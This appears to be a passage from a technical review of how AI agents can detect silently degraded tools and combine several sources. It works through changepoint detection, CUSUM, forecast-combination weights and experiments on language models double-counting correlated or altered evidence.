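A fixed forgetting factor discards old checks at the same speed whether or not anything suspicious has happened, while in a hidden Markov model the speed depends on the results. In the simplest version of the model, the tool is in either a good state, with a reliability of 0.95, or a bad state, with a reliability of 0.5, and the agent can't directly observe which. Between checks, the tool switches state with a fixed probability, the *hazard rate*, which in this example is 0.01 in both directions.

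The agent stores one number, the probability that the tool is in the bad state, and updates it in two steps at each check. It first allows for a switch since the last check, so a probability of b becomes 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b). It then uses Bayes' rule to update this probability according to whether the tool's output was correct. An error is ten times as likely in the bad state as in the good one (0.50 against 0.05), while a correct output is about half as likely (0.50 against 0.95).

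| Latest check | Probability of the bad state before the result | Probability after the result | Expected reliability of the next output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, after a long run of correct outputs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| First error | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Second error in a row | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Third error in a row | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

One error is weak evidence that the tool has changed, because a good tool makes one in every twenty checks anyway. If the next two outputs are correct, the probability of the bad state falls back to 0.10 and then 0.06. Two errors in a row are stronger evidence, because a good tool produces such a pair only about once in 420 checks, while under this model it breaks about once in 100.

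A bad guess at the hazard rate has a fairly small effect on how quickly an agent detects a change. With a hazard rate of 0.001, the probability of the bad state is 0.18 after two errors and 0.69 after three. Each error multiplies the odds by ten, so a guess that is off by a factor of ten changes the number of errors needed by about one. Chauvin and colleagues found fewer than one suspected change per endpoint per year in hosted language models. As a rough starting point, that gives a hazard rate of at most 0.0003 for an agent that checks ten outputs a day, and at most 0.02 for one that checks a single output a week. Bharti's registry data suggest a higher rate for tools that are new or have recently changed.

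A more serious weakness is that the agent has to specify the bad state in advance. Suppose it sets the bad state at an accuracy of 0.5, and the tool slips only from 0.95 to 0.85. The tool's error rate has tripled, but on average its outputs still count as evidence for the good state, because a tool in the bad state would make many more errors. The same is true of any error rate below about 22%.

### Estimating the time since the last change

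*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that an agent can use without specifying in advance what a broken tool looks like. The method tracks the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. The agent doesn't know the run length, so it keeps a probability for each possible value. For each value, it also keeps a separate estimate of the tool's reliability, using only the checks within that run.

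When a new result arrives, the agent multiplies each run length's probability by the probability that the matching estimate gave the result. It moves a share of each product, equal to the hazard rate, to a run length of zero, which means the tool has just changed, and moves the rest to a run one check longer. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one and adds the result to each run's counts. Its forecast for the next output is the average of the estimates, weighted by the probabilities of their run lengths.

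Suppose the earlier tool, with 95 correct outputs in 100 checks, makes errors on its next three outputs. If nothing has changed, the Beta estimate gives three errors in a row a probability of about 0.0003. If the tool changed just before the first error and the agent starts again from a = 2 and b = 1, that probability is 0.1. The fresh start is then about 3.4 times as probable as no change, even with a hazard rate of only 0.01. The expected reliability is 0.33 under the fresh start and 0.92 under no change. The agent's forecast lies between these two estimates and moves toward the fresh-start estimate with every further error.

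Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from drilling a well, on daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and on the dates of coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. In the drilling data, the drops in run length matched the abrupt shifts in the measurements well. They set the hazard rates by hand, at one change per 250 observations for the first two and one per 1,000 weeks for the disasters. The method also assumes that reliability is constant within a run and that the new level has nothing to do with the old one. An abrupt break fits that description. The frozen price database doesn't, since it gets a little worse every day, and the method can only approximate its decline by a series of steps. (The fixed-share algorithm, which combines several sources, allows for change in a similar way.)

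### How long detection must take

An operator may need only an alarm when the tool gets worse, not a running estimate. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for this called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each check adds the log-likelihood ratio of "changed" against "unchanged" to a score, and the score resets to zero whenever it would become negative. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

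When testing for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 50%, each error adds log(0.50/0.05) = 2.30 to the score and each correct output subtracts 0.64. Suppose the alarm threshold is log(1,000), or 6.91. If the results are correct, error, correct, correct, error, error, correct, error, the score goes 0, 2.30, 1.66, 1.02, 3.32, 5.62, 4.98, 7.28, and the eighth check sets off the alarm. Three errors in a row would also set it off. Because the score resets at zero instead of going negative, a thousand earlier correct outputs don't delay the alarm as they would with a plain average.

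A lower threshold catches changes sooner but sounds more false alarms. Gary Lorden worked out the terms of this trade in 1971. His result uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which here is the average log-likelihood ratio that one check contributes once the tool has changed. If the error rate rises from p to q, the divergence is

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the average contribution is negative before the change and positive after it, so the score hovers near zero and then starts to climb. Lorden showed that when false alarms are rare, the shortest delay any test can guarantee is roughly

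delay ≈ log(checks between false alarms)/D

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains that the permitted rate of false alarms determines how much evidence the test must collect before it stops, and that D is how much evidence each observation supplies. Lorden measured the worst-case delay over all possible change times and all observations before the change. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, report that Lorden proved CUSUM optimal only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and that George Moustakides proved it exactly optimal at any false alarm rate in 1986.

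| Rise in error rate | D | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 checks | Delay at one per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% to 50% | 0.83 | 8 | 11 |
| 5% to 20% | 0.14 | 49 | 66 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.021 | 330 | 450 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay in detecting a change by only a third. The size of the change affects the delay far more. A tool whose errors have merely doubled takes about forty times as long to detect as one whose reliability has collapsed, even though the doubling may cost the firm a lot of money.

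The formula is inaccurate for small changes. A CUSUM test tuned to exactly one false alarm per 1,000 checks would detect the rise from 5% to 10% in about 100 checks on average, while the formula gives 330. For the rise to 50%, the formula is only a couple of checks too high. The ranking still holds, but the bottom row of the table is best read as an order of magnitude.

Detection time is counted in checked outputs, and most agents check few of them. If an operator checks one answer in twenty, eight checks take 160 calls, and the broken tool gets about 80 of those wrong. If the correct answer arrives only with the supplier's invoice two weeks later, detection takes two weeks longer.

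Checks reveal a change sooner if they target the queries where the tool is most likely to fail. After the freeze, the error rate of the building firm's price tool rose from 2% to 7.8% across all queries, but was 60% on fast-moving goods. By Lorden's formula, random spot checks would need about 140 results to reveal the change, while checks on fast-moving goods would need about four. The operator has to suspect in advance that a price tool will fail on fast-moving goods, which isn't hard in this case.

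Like the two-state model, CUSUM has the weakness that someone must specify the new error rate. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe Lorden's extension, which instead calculates the score using whichever new rate best fits the recent results and is still optimal in the limit of rare false alarms.

### A changed tool or a changed world?

These methods all assume that someone learns which outputs were correct. An agent that never finds out can still monitor the outputs themselves, but even a large number of them may not show whether the tool's reliability has changed. Suppose the firm also has a stock tool that answers yes or no when asked whether the supplier has an item. The supplier has 90% of items in stock and the tool is right 95% of the time, so it answers yes to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of queries. One month the share of yes answers falls to 70%. The tool may be as reliable as before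 and the supplier's stock may have fallen to about 72% of items, or stock may be unchanged and the tool's reliability may have dropped to 75%. Either change would produce the same 70% share, so if each query concerns a different item, the agent couldn't tell which had happened even from a million more answers.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. The agent has to infer two numbers from one, the share of yes answers, so it needs more information. Checked outputs help most directly, and an operator can produce them on demand by planting test queries with known answers. A second source also helps, although a disagreement between two tools doesn't show which of them is wrong.

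The remaining option is to use prior knowledge of how the world behaves. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a deployed system that logs the inputs and outputs of every tool call and has a separate agent review the logs in batches. One endpoint silently switched from percentages to decimals, returning 0.75 where it used to return 75. The reviewing agent detected the switch without any checked outputs, because the distribution of values had shifted. This case was easy because a real change in the quantities being measured would almost never shrink every percentage a hundredfold overnight.

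Prior knowledge can expose even the frozen price database, whose outputs all look normal. If 3% of prices change each day, about 19 of every 100 should differ from those of a week earlier. An agent that repeats 100 of last week's queries and gets 100 identical answers therefore has very strong evidence of a freeze. Without knowing how often prices usually change, it couldn't rule out that the supplier had changed few or no prices that week.

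Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes routinely running change-point alarms on deployed language model systems. The operator would reduce each interaction to a score, such as agreement with later feedback, and apply a test like CUSUM to the stream of scores. Xie notes that the users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system or the tools might shift, but does not test the proposal experimentally. An alarm on an overall score can show that something has changed but not which of these changed, so an operator could mistakenly suspend a tool when users have started asking harder questions.

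In Itkin's experiments, detectors that relied on indirect signs were much slower than the theoretical minimum. They had to notice when a language model started making things up as it wrote. They used 33 features of each token, such as the probabilities the model had assigned, and the minimum delay under Lorden's formula was about 1.3 tokens for one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With the missed cases included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score that the detectors computed, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the features. Even this performance depended on outputs checked in advance, because human annotators had to mark the false passages in the training data.

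### How people track changing sources

People face the same problem with advisers and with games of chance. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which 18 volunteers bet repeatedly on blue or green. For 120 rounds, blue was correct 75% of the time. For another 170, the favored color was correct 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 rounds. Half of the volunteers did the two phases in reverse order. The volunteers gave recent results more weight in the volatile phase, and their average learning rates were close to those of a Bayesian learner that estimated the volatility as it went along. That learner also predicted their choices better than simpler models whose learning rates the researchers had fitted to the data.

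*Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) built on a later experiment of Behrens's by adding a human adviser. Sixteen players bet on a lottery whose odds they could see. Each had an adviser with better information, whose pay sometimes rewarded honest advice and sometimes rewarded misleading advice. The model that best explained the players' choices was one in which they tracked both how accurate the advice was and how changeable the adviser's intentions were. Players also relied more on their estimate of the adviser's accuracy when they thought the adviser's intentions were stable.

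People seem to be worse at recognizing noise than volatility. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants correctly learned faster when outcomes were volatile, but did not learn more slowly overall when outcomes were noisier. However, *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* cites experiments in which volatility had the opposite effect.

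Trust also tends to fall faster than it recovers. In *A Negative Reputation Reduces Trust Despite Trustworthy Behavior*, participants adjusted within ten rounds when a partner's behavior contradicted the partner's reputation, but they lost trust in partners who turned selfish faster than they gained trust in partners who turned cooperative. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people put less weight on a machine's recommendations when its accuracy dropped, and did not fully restore that weight when its accuracy recovered. They may have needed the machine less by then, because their own first judgments had improved with practice.

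Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. In the two-state model, three errors in a row raise the probability of the bad state from 0.01 to 0.96, but it then takes five correct outputs in a row to bring that probability below 0.5. A correct output is weak evidence of repair because a broken tool is still right half the time.

People also face the identification problem when they get no feedback. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants chose between an adviser who was often right and one who often agreed with them. Those who never learned the right answers showed no consistent preference, while those who received feedback strongly preferred the accurate adviser.

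## How should several sources be combined when one may have degraded?

A second source gives an agent some protection against a silent change even before anyone detects it, and the amount depends on how the sources are weighted. Most of the theory comes from economic forecasting, where people have combined rival predictions of growth and inflation for more than fifty years. This theory covers numerical estimates, so suppose the building firm's agent has to tell site managers how many days an order will take to arrive. A supplier tool and a carrier tool each estimate this number, and both are *unbiased*, meaning their errors average to zero. The supplier tool's errors have a variance (average squared error) of 1, so it typically misses by about a day. The carrier tool's errors have a variance of 4, so it typically misses by about two days.

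### The best fixed weights

Bates and Granger published the best weights for this problem in 1969. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and Reid with the first general method for combining forecasts optimally. If the supplier tool gets a weight of w and the carrier tool gets 1 − w, the combined estimate has an error variance of

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the two tools' error variances and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The weight that makes this as small as possible is

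w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the errors are uncorrelated, each tool's weight should be proportional to one divided by its variance. This gives the supplier tool a weight of 0.8 and the carrier tool 0.2. If the supplier tool returns 10 days and the carrier tool returns 15, the agent should answer 11. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.80, which is lower than either tool's variance alone, while equal weights give 1.25.

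Now suppose the supplier tool silently worsens to a variance of 9, which means a typical error of three days. An agent that keeps the old weights has a combined variance of 5.92 and would do better to use the carrier tool alone. Equal weights reduce the variance to 3.25. The best weights, about 0.31 for the supplier tool and 0.69 for the carrier tool, reduce it to 2.77. Equal weights therefore achieve most of the possible improvement, even if the agent never detects the change.

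The best weights also depend on whether the tools' errors are correlated, as they might be if both tools rely on the same traffic data. With the original variances and a correlation of 0.5, the supplier tool's best weight is 1, and the carrier tool adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 1.33 and −0.33, so the agent should combine a supplier estimate of 10 days and a carrier estimate of 15 into 8.3 days. The result is below both estimates because, when the tools err together and the carrier tool errs by more, a carrier estimate far above the supplier's suggests that both are too high. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that one of the weights turns negative whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which here is 0.5.

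Negative weights are dangerous when a tool's reliability can change. If the supplier tool's variance rises to 9 while the correlation stays at 0.8, weights of 1.33 and −0.33 give a combined variance of 12.2, which is higher than the variance of either tool alone.

### Why a simple average is hard to beat

The agent doesn't know the error variances, so it has to estimate them from past errors, as forecasters do. Weights estimated this way often perform worse than a simple average. Stock and Watson named this repeated finding the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015). *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) demonstrates it with a survey of professional forecasters of US economic growth. Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters, estimated the best weights for each group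 on the first two-thirds of its record, and tested them on the rest. The simple average beat the estimated weights in more than half of the groups.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the error in the weight is independent of the new estimates, it increases the combined estimate's variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two tools' estimates.

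In the delivery example this cost is small. If the agent estimates each tool's variance from ten checked deliveries and ignores correlation, the combined variance rises on average from 0.80 to about 0.86, still well below the 1.25 of equal weights. But suppose the tools' variances were 1 and 1.2. The best weights would then give 0.545 and equal weights 0.550, and the agent would need about 120 checks before its estimated weights did better than equal ones. (Both figures assume normally distributed, uncorrelated errors.)

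So estimation error explains the puzzle only if the possible gain is also small, and Elliott's data suggest that it usually is. The forecasters in the survey had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors, and only one of 1,229 pairs was negatively correlated. Elliott proves that equal weights are exactly optimal whenever the sum of a source's variance and covariances is the same for every source, which is true of many different patterns of error.

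Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual statistical tests are also at fault, because they can rarely tell good weights from equal ones. In one of their simulations, the best weight was 0.25, far from the equal weight of 0.5, yet with fewer than 1,000 observations the test detected the advantage of estimated weights less than half the time. They attribute this to the standard practice of fitting the forecasting models first and the weights afterwards, and recommend fitting both together. An agent can't do that with tools it doesn't control. With the usual tests, an operator who has only fifty checked outputs should not expect to show that one set of weights beats another, unless the tools differ greatly.

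Another explanation is that the sources change. Qian and colleagues cite work by Hendry and Clements showing that when such changes occur and every forecasting model is somewhat wrong, methods that try to find the best weights can do worse than a simple average. In the delivery example, compared with keeping the old weights forever, equal weights raise the agent's variance by 0.45 while the supplier tool works and lower it by 2.67 once the tool has degraded. Equal weights are therefore better overall if the tool is degraded more than about 14% of the time. The supplier tool's variance has to rise above about 2.15 before equal weights do better than the old ones.

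Qian and colleagues add two reasons to be less impressed by the simple average. Analysts usually discard poor forecasts before combining the rest, which leaves candidates of similar quality. Researchers may also say little about the average when it performs badly. An operator who chose tools for convenience may not have screened out the poor ones.

### Adaptive and shrunken weights

Letting the weights change as the sources change has worked better in numerical examples than on real economic data. In 1987, Diebold and Pauly proposed giving recent errors more influence or letting the weights drift over time, and in their numerical examples this greatly reduced the error after a structural change. But in the Stock and Watson study of output growth in seven countries, the most successful methods were the ones that adapted least to the data, including the simple average.

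These results are compatible, because adapting helps when changes are large and there are many checks. Suppose the agent re-estimates both variances after every checked delivery with a forgetting factor of 0.9. While the supplier tool works, the noise in the weights raises the combined variance only from 0.80 to 0.83. Ten checks after the tool degrades, the combined variance averages about 3.1, slightly lower than with equal weights, and it later settles near 2.9. If the tool's variance had risen from 1 to just 2, even perfect new weights would have lowered the combined variance only from 1.44 to 1.33. Quarterly economic data provide four checks a year, so ten checks would take two and a half years.

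*Shrinkage* moves the estimated weights part of the way towards equal weights. Elliott describes a 1990 version by Diebold and Pauly that averages the estimated and equal weights. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (Thompson, Qian and Vasnev, 2022) discusses a version that adds a constant to every source's estimated variance. The larger the constant, the closer the weights come to being equal. Adding 2.5 to variances of 1 and 4 changes the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.65 and 0.35, halfway to equal. While the tool works, this increases the error variance by only a quarter as much as equal weights would. After the tool degrades, it removes more than half of the extra error variance that the original weights have compared with equal weights.

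| Weights (supplier tool, carrier tool) | Combined variance before the change | Combined variance after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (best before) | 0.80 | 5.92 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 (shrunk halfway) | 0.91 | 4.29 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Re-estimated, forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.83 | 3.1 after ten checks, later 2.9 |
| 0.31 and 0.69 (best after) | 2.01 | 2.77 |
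| 0 and 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Thompson and colleagues also tried sharing information between related forecasting tasks, such as inflation and unemployment, so that a forecaster's record on one affected the weights for the other. In tests on a European Central Bank survey, partial sharing typically did better than complete sharing or none. An agent with few checks could similarly let a tool's record on screwdrivers affect its weight for copper pipe. But complete sharing would hide a change that affects only some products, as an average over all products does.

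### When the average fails

The average of two sources with uncorrelated errors has a higher variance than the better source alone whenever the other source has more than three times its variance. In the example, this was true even before anything changed, since the average had a variance of 1.25 and the better source had 1.00. If the supplier tool's variance rose to 100, equal weights would give a variance of 26, while ignoring the tool would give 4.

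Redundant sources can also make an equal average less accurate. Suppose a third tool repeats the degraded supplier tool's answers. An equal average then gives the supplier's estimate two-thirds of the weight, and the combined variance rises from 3.25 to 4.44. Qian and colleagues found in simulations that adding a poor or redundant forecast can substantially change how well the simple average performs, and they dispute the average's reputation for robustness.

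A single wild value distorts the median less than the mean. If the supplier tool starts to return hours instead of days, and three tools return 240, 10 and 12, the mean is 87 but the median is 12. Trimming, or dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives the same result as the median with three sources. When all three sources are equally good and independent, with normal errors, the median has about a third more variance than the mean. With two sources, the median equals the mean and gives no extra protection. If two of three tools share a fault, the median reflects that fault.

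*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports little agreement on whether the mean or the median forecasts economic and business data more accurately, though it cites evidence in favor of trimming when the individual forecasts vary widely. Both the mean and the median do well for such simple methods. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly series, and a median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts.

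### Keeping a way back for a recovered tool

An agent that learns to ignore a broken tool also has to notice when somebody repairs it. The fixed-share algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, does this by never letting any source's weight reach zero. After each checked output, it takes three steps:

1. It multiplies each source's weight by e to the power −η × loss, where the loss measures how wrong the source was and η sets how harshly the algorithm punishes errors.
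2. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It takes a fixed share α of each source's weight and divides it equally among the other sources.

If v is a source's weight after rescaling and there are N sources, its weight for the next round is

(1 − α)v + α(1 − v)/(N − 1)

A source that has lost almost all its weight gets back about α/(N − 1) in every round. With two sources, this is the same calculation that the two-state model of a tool uses to allow for the tool changing state between checks, with α as the hazard rate.

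Suppose a miss halves a tool's weight, α is 0.01, and the supplier tool has just missed 200 deliveries in a row that the carrier tool got right. Without the sharing step, the supplier tool's weight would be the carrier tool's weight halved 200 times. After a repair, it would have to be right on 200 deliveries that the carrier tool got wrong before their weights were equal. With sharing, its weight never falls below 0.01, and it levels off at about 0.02 during the run of misses. After the repair, six deliveries on which only the supplier tool is right raise its weight above one half, whether the bad spell lasted 50 deliveries or 5,000. Sharing also keeps a tool's weight from rising above 0.99, however long its good record.

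Herbster and Warmuth proved that the algorithm does nearly as well as someone who knew in advance which source to follow and when to switch. The guarantee holds regardless of why or when sources fail. Suppose two tools return probabilities, and the loss on each question is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. Over 1,000 questions with two switches, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that person's by at most about 15, if α matches the true rate of switching.

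To keep this guarantee, an agent has to continue calling tools it doesn't currently rely on, because the algorithm can only detect a recovery if it scores every source in every round. The minimum weight can also distort the answer if the agent uses it when averaging. A supplier tool with a weight of 0.02 that returns 240 days instead of 10 adds almost five days to the answer. It would be safer to use the small weight only for tracking the tool's reliability, and to leave the tool out of the answer until its weight has recovered.

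### Few checks and answers that cannot be averaged

Many tool outputs, such as product codes, cannot be averaged. For yes/no questions and independent tools, the best combination is a weighted vote in which each tool's weight is its log-odds of being right. If one tool has a reliability of 0.9, two others have 0.7 each, and the agent has no initial reason to favor either answer, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The agent therefore follows the best tool even when the other two disagree with it, and is right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for an equal vote.

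If the best tool's accuracy silently drops to 0.6, an agent with the old weights still follows it and is right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right 74% of the time, the most that any weighting of these three tools could then achieve. As with delivery times, the equal vote is much more accurate after a change, though slightly less accurate in normal times.

An agent with only two tools and no opinion of its own gains nothing from a vote, because it must still follow one or the other whenever they disagree. Qian and colleagues distinguish between matching the best single source and the more ambitious goal of beating all of them. They report that the unavoidable added error from learning is much lower for the first goal. It rises with the logarithm of the number of sources, while the added error from learning the best weighted combination rises, with plenty of data, roughly in proportion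 to their number. For an agent with few checked outputs, choosing which tool to follow is often the more realistic goal. The agent's fallback can act as a third vote if it doesn't make the same errors as the tools.

### Tools that share a backend

Suppose the firm adds a second price tool that reads from the same frozen database as the first. Both return 89 euros for the drill. An agent that treats them as independent becomes more confident in that price, although the second result adds no new information.

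For numerical estimates with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair of errors, n sources are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three tools with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.15. However many tools the agent adds, the total never exceeds 1/ρ, or 1.25. This doesn't contradict the advice of Smith and Wallis, who favor ignoring correlations when estimating weights. Two equally good tools deserve equal weights whatever their correlation, so ignoring it does no harm to the answer. It does harm the agent's confidence in the answer, and with it any decision about whether to check further.

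Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that an agent generally can't tell from reports alone whether they are independent. Two tools that read a price of 89 euros from one database produce the same output as two tools that looked up the price separately, but the agent should be more confident in the second case. Bara calls the underlying piece of evidence a root. An extra report that adds nothing to the reports already received is called an epistemic Sybil extension, after attacks in which one person creates many false identities.

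In Bara's experiments, language model agents read synthetic documents and reported estimates. Combining reports on a single root as if they were independent produced a range that contained the truth in 94% of cases with 1 report but only 26% with 32. Each reading of a document had some errors of its own, but errors across readings had a correlation of 0.72, so by the formula above, 32 readings are worth about 1.4 independent ones. An automatic filter that removed similar-looking reports did not solve the problem. Its output depended strongly on how the reports were worded and hardly changed when the true number of roots changed fourfold.

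Language models used as tools may share errors even when they share no data source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, every pair did so more often than the 12.7% expected by chance, and on another, 97.5% of pairs exceeded the chance rate. Agreement was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. An operator who replaces a weak second model with a strong one may therefore get better answers that are less independent of the first model's.

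Shared errors can also reveal a shared backend. Two good tools will agree on most correct answers even if their sources are independent, so that agreement is weak evidence of a shared backend. But if two price tools both return 89 euros when the true price is 99, they very probably have the same source, because independent mistakes would seldom produce the same figure. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites database research by Dong and colleagues that infers copying from agreement between outputs and from the timing of updates. An operator could do something similar with planted test questions, or ask the vendors where their data come from.

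### Do language models count the same evidence twice?

An agent usually relies on its language model, rather than a formula, to combine tool outputs. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether models account for dependence among those outputs.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models false claims about invented people, backed by news reports from invented outlets. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% with one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so acceptance didn't simply rise with the number of copies. When all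 three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. Tools that have different names but share a database could therefore be especially misleading, although the experiment used news reports rather than tool outputs.

The researchers then added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note made no significant difference to the two small models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate dropped to zero. This was an overcorrection, because three copies of a report should count as much as one, and the model had accepted 64% of the claims when given a single report.

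Splitting the same evidence across more records can also change how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the content the same and varied the number of records. Across six models, splitting the content into more records added 10 to 33 percentage points of support, and merging separate records removed 9 to 32. An agent could therefore give more weight to a tool that returns one finding as five search results.

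The most exact test covers newer models. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, asked models for the probability that a yes/no statement was true. Two independent sources each sent three reports, and every report had a reliability of 0.65. The researchers varied how strongly the errors within one source were correlated, told the models the exact figures, and compared their answers with the correct ones from Bayes' rule. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that ran without its reasoning mode, gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level:

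| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Worth implied by Claude Haiku 5.5's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

In the last row, the three reports are effectively copies. Together they should raise the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.65, but counting them as 2.91 reports raises it to 0.86. Two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, overcounted copies even more, at 3.4 and 5.5 reports. GPT-6 Luna erred differently, mostly staying close to the starting probability. So not every model overcounts, and Kawada and Kellis also saw signs that many models are sensitive to some forms of dependence.

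Shao and colleagues also tested a common remedy, an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and count it once. When the reports were copies, this nearly eliminated Haiku's error. When the reports were independent despite coming from one source, the instruction made Haiku less accurate and harmed Opus and Sol even more. Those two discarded good evidence by following it, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose from practically zero to 0.044. A milder note, which said that copies add nothing but different original reports may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, but it also helped less in the cases where Haiku most needed it.

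An agent will rarely have such complete information about its tools. When the researchers replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description and withheld the related figures, Opus matched the full-information answer on 319 of 998 problems, down from all 998, and Sol matched it on 435. Neither could have matched it reliably without the missing numbers, but both still adjusted in the right direction as dependence increased. The strong models seem able to do the calculation, so they are more likely to lack information about which tools depend on each other.

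Training can improve how smaller models use that information. Huang and colleagues trained two models of about four billion parameters on synthetic reports, each stating whether it was a new observation or a repeat. Part of the training rewarded the models for leaving their answer unchanged after a repeat and for updating by the right amount after new evidence. After eight repeats of old evidence, these models' log-odds had drifted by about 0.1, compared with about 1 for models trained only to give the right probabilities. The models trained this way still responded to new observations, so they had not just learned to ignore later reports. But every report in these tests came with a correct account of its origin. Two price tools that share a database without disclosing it would not provide one.

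## How often do agents adopt wrong tool outputs?

To study what agents do with wrong tool outputs, researchers usually alter what a working tool returns and count how often the error reaches the agent's answer. Two 2024 studies did this in a simple setting, where a model received one tool's output or one document and answered one question.

### Broken calculators and altered documents

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), giving them a broken calculator's output for each. The outputs had a wrong digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign, and the instructions gave no hint of this. GPT-3.5 answered 23% of the problems correctly and GPT-4 answered 76%. Telling them to reason step by step raised these figures to 46% and 86%. Some models did far worse with the broken calculator than with no calculator.

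The models could often recognize such errors when the researchers asked them only to accept or reject outputs. With half the outputs correct, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time and GPT-3.5 79%. Whether the models rejected a wrong output depended more on how many characters were wrong than on how far off the number was. All five models rejected wrong outputs much less often when the correct answer was above a million.

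In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran a similar test with retrieved documents. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and paired each with a document containing the answer. They then made copies of the documents with errors ranging from subtle to absurd. When the model knew the answer and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, 31%. Larger errors misled the models less often. Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers, but only slightly. Each ten-point increase in confidence lowered the share of answers that followed the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

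Whether 61% is too high depends on how often documents are wrong in practice. GPT-4o answered correctly 47% of the time without a document and 94% of the time with a correct one. With an altered document, it kept about a third of its correct answers, so its accuracy was roughly 15%. By Kawada and Kellis's threshold, documents help GPT-4o whenever more than about 40% of them are correct. Wu and colleagues caution that their dataset has many more errors than a real system would encounter.

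*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports results for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that imply nearly the same threshold. It scores methods on the ClashEval questions by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A method that does not use the document scored about −9 whether or not the document was correct. A method that amplifies the document's influence scored 79 on correct documents and −67 on altered ones, so it scores higher overall when more than about 40% of documents are correct.

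### Fourteen models and three tools

More recent experiments use agents that choose their own tool calls and can call again if a result looks odd. In the most detailed of these, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them small or mid-sized, with three tools. They altered only the part of each output that mattered for the answer.

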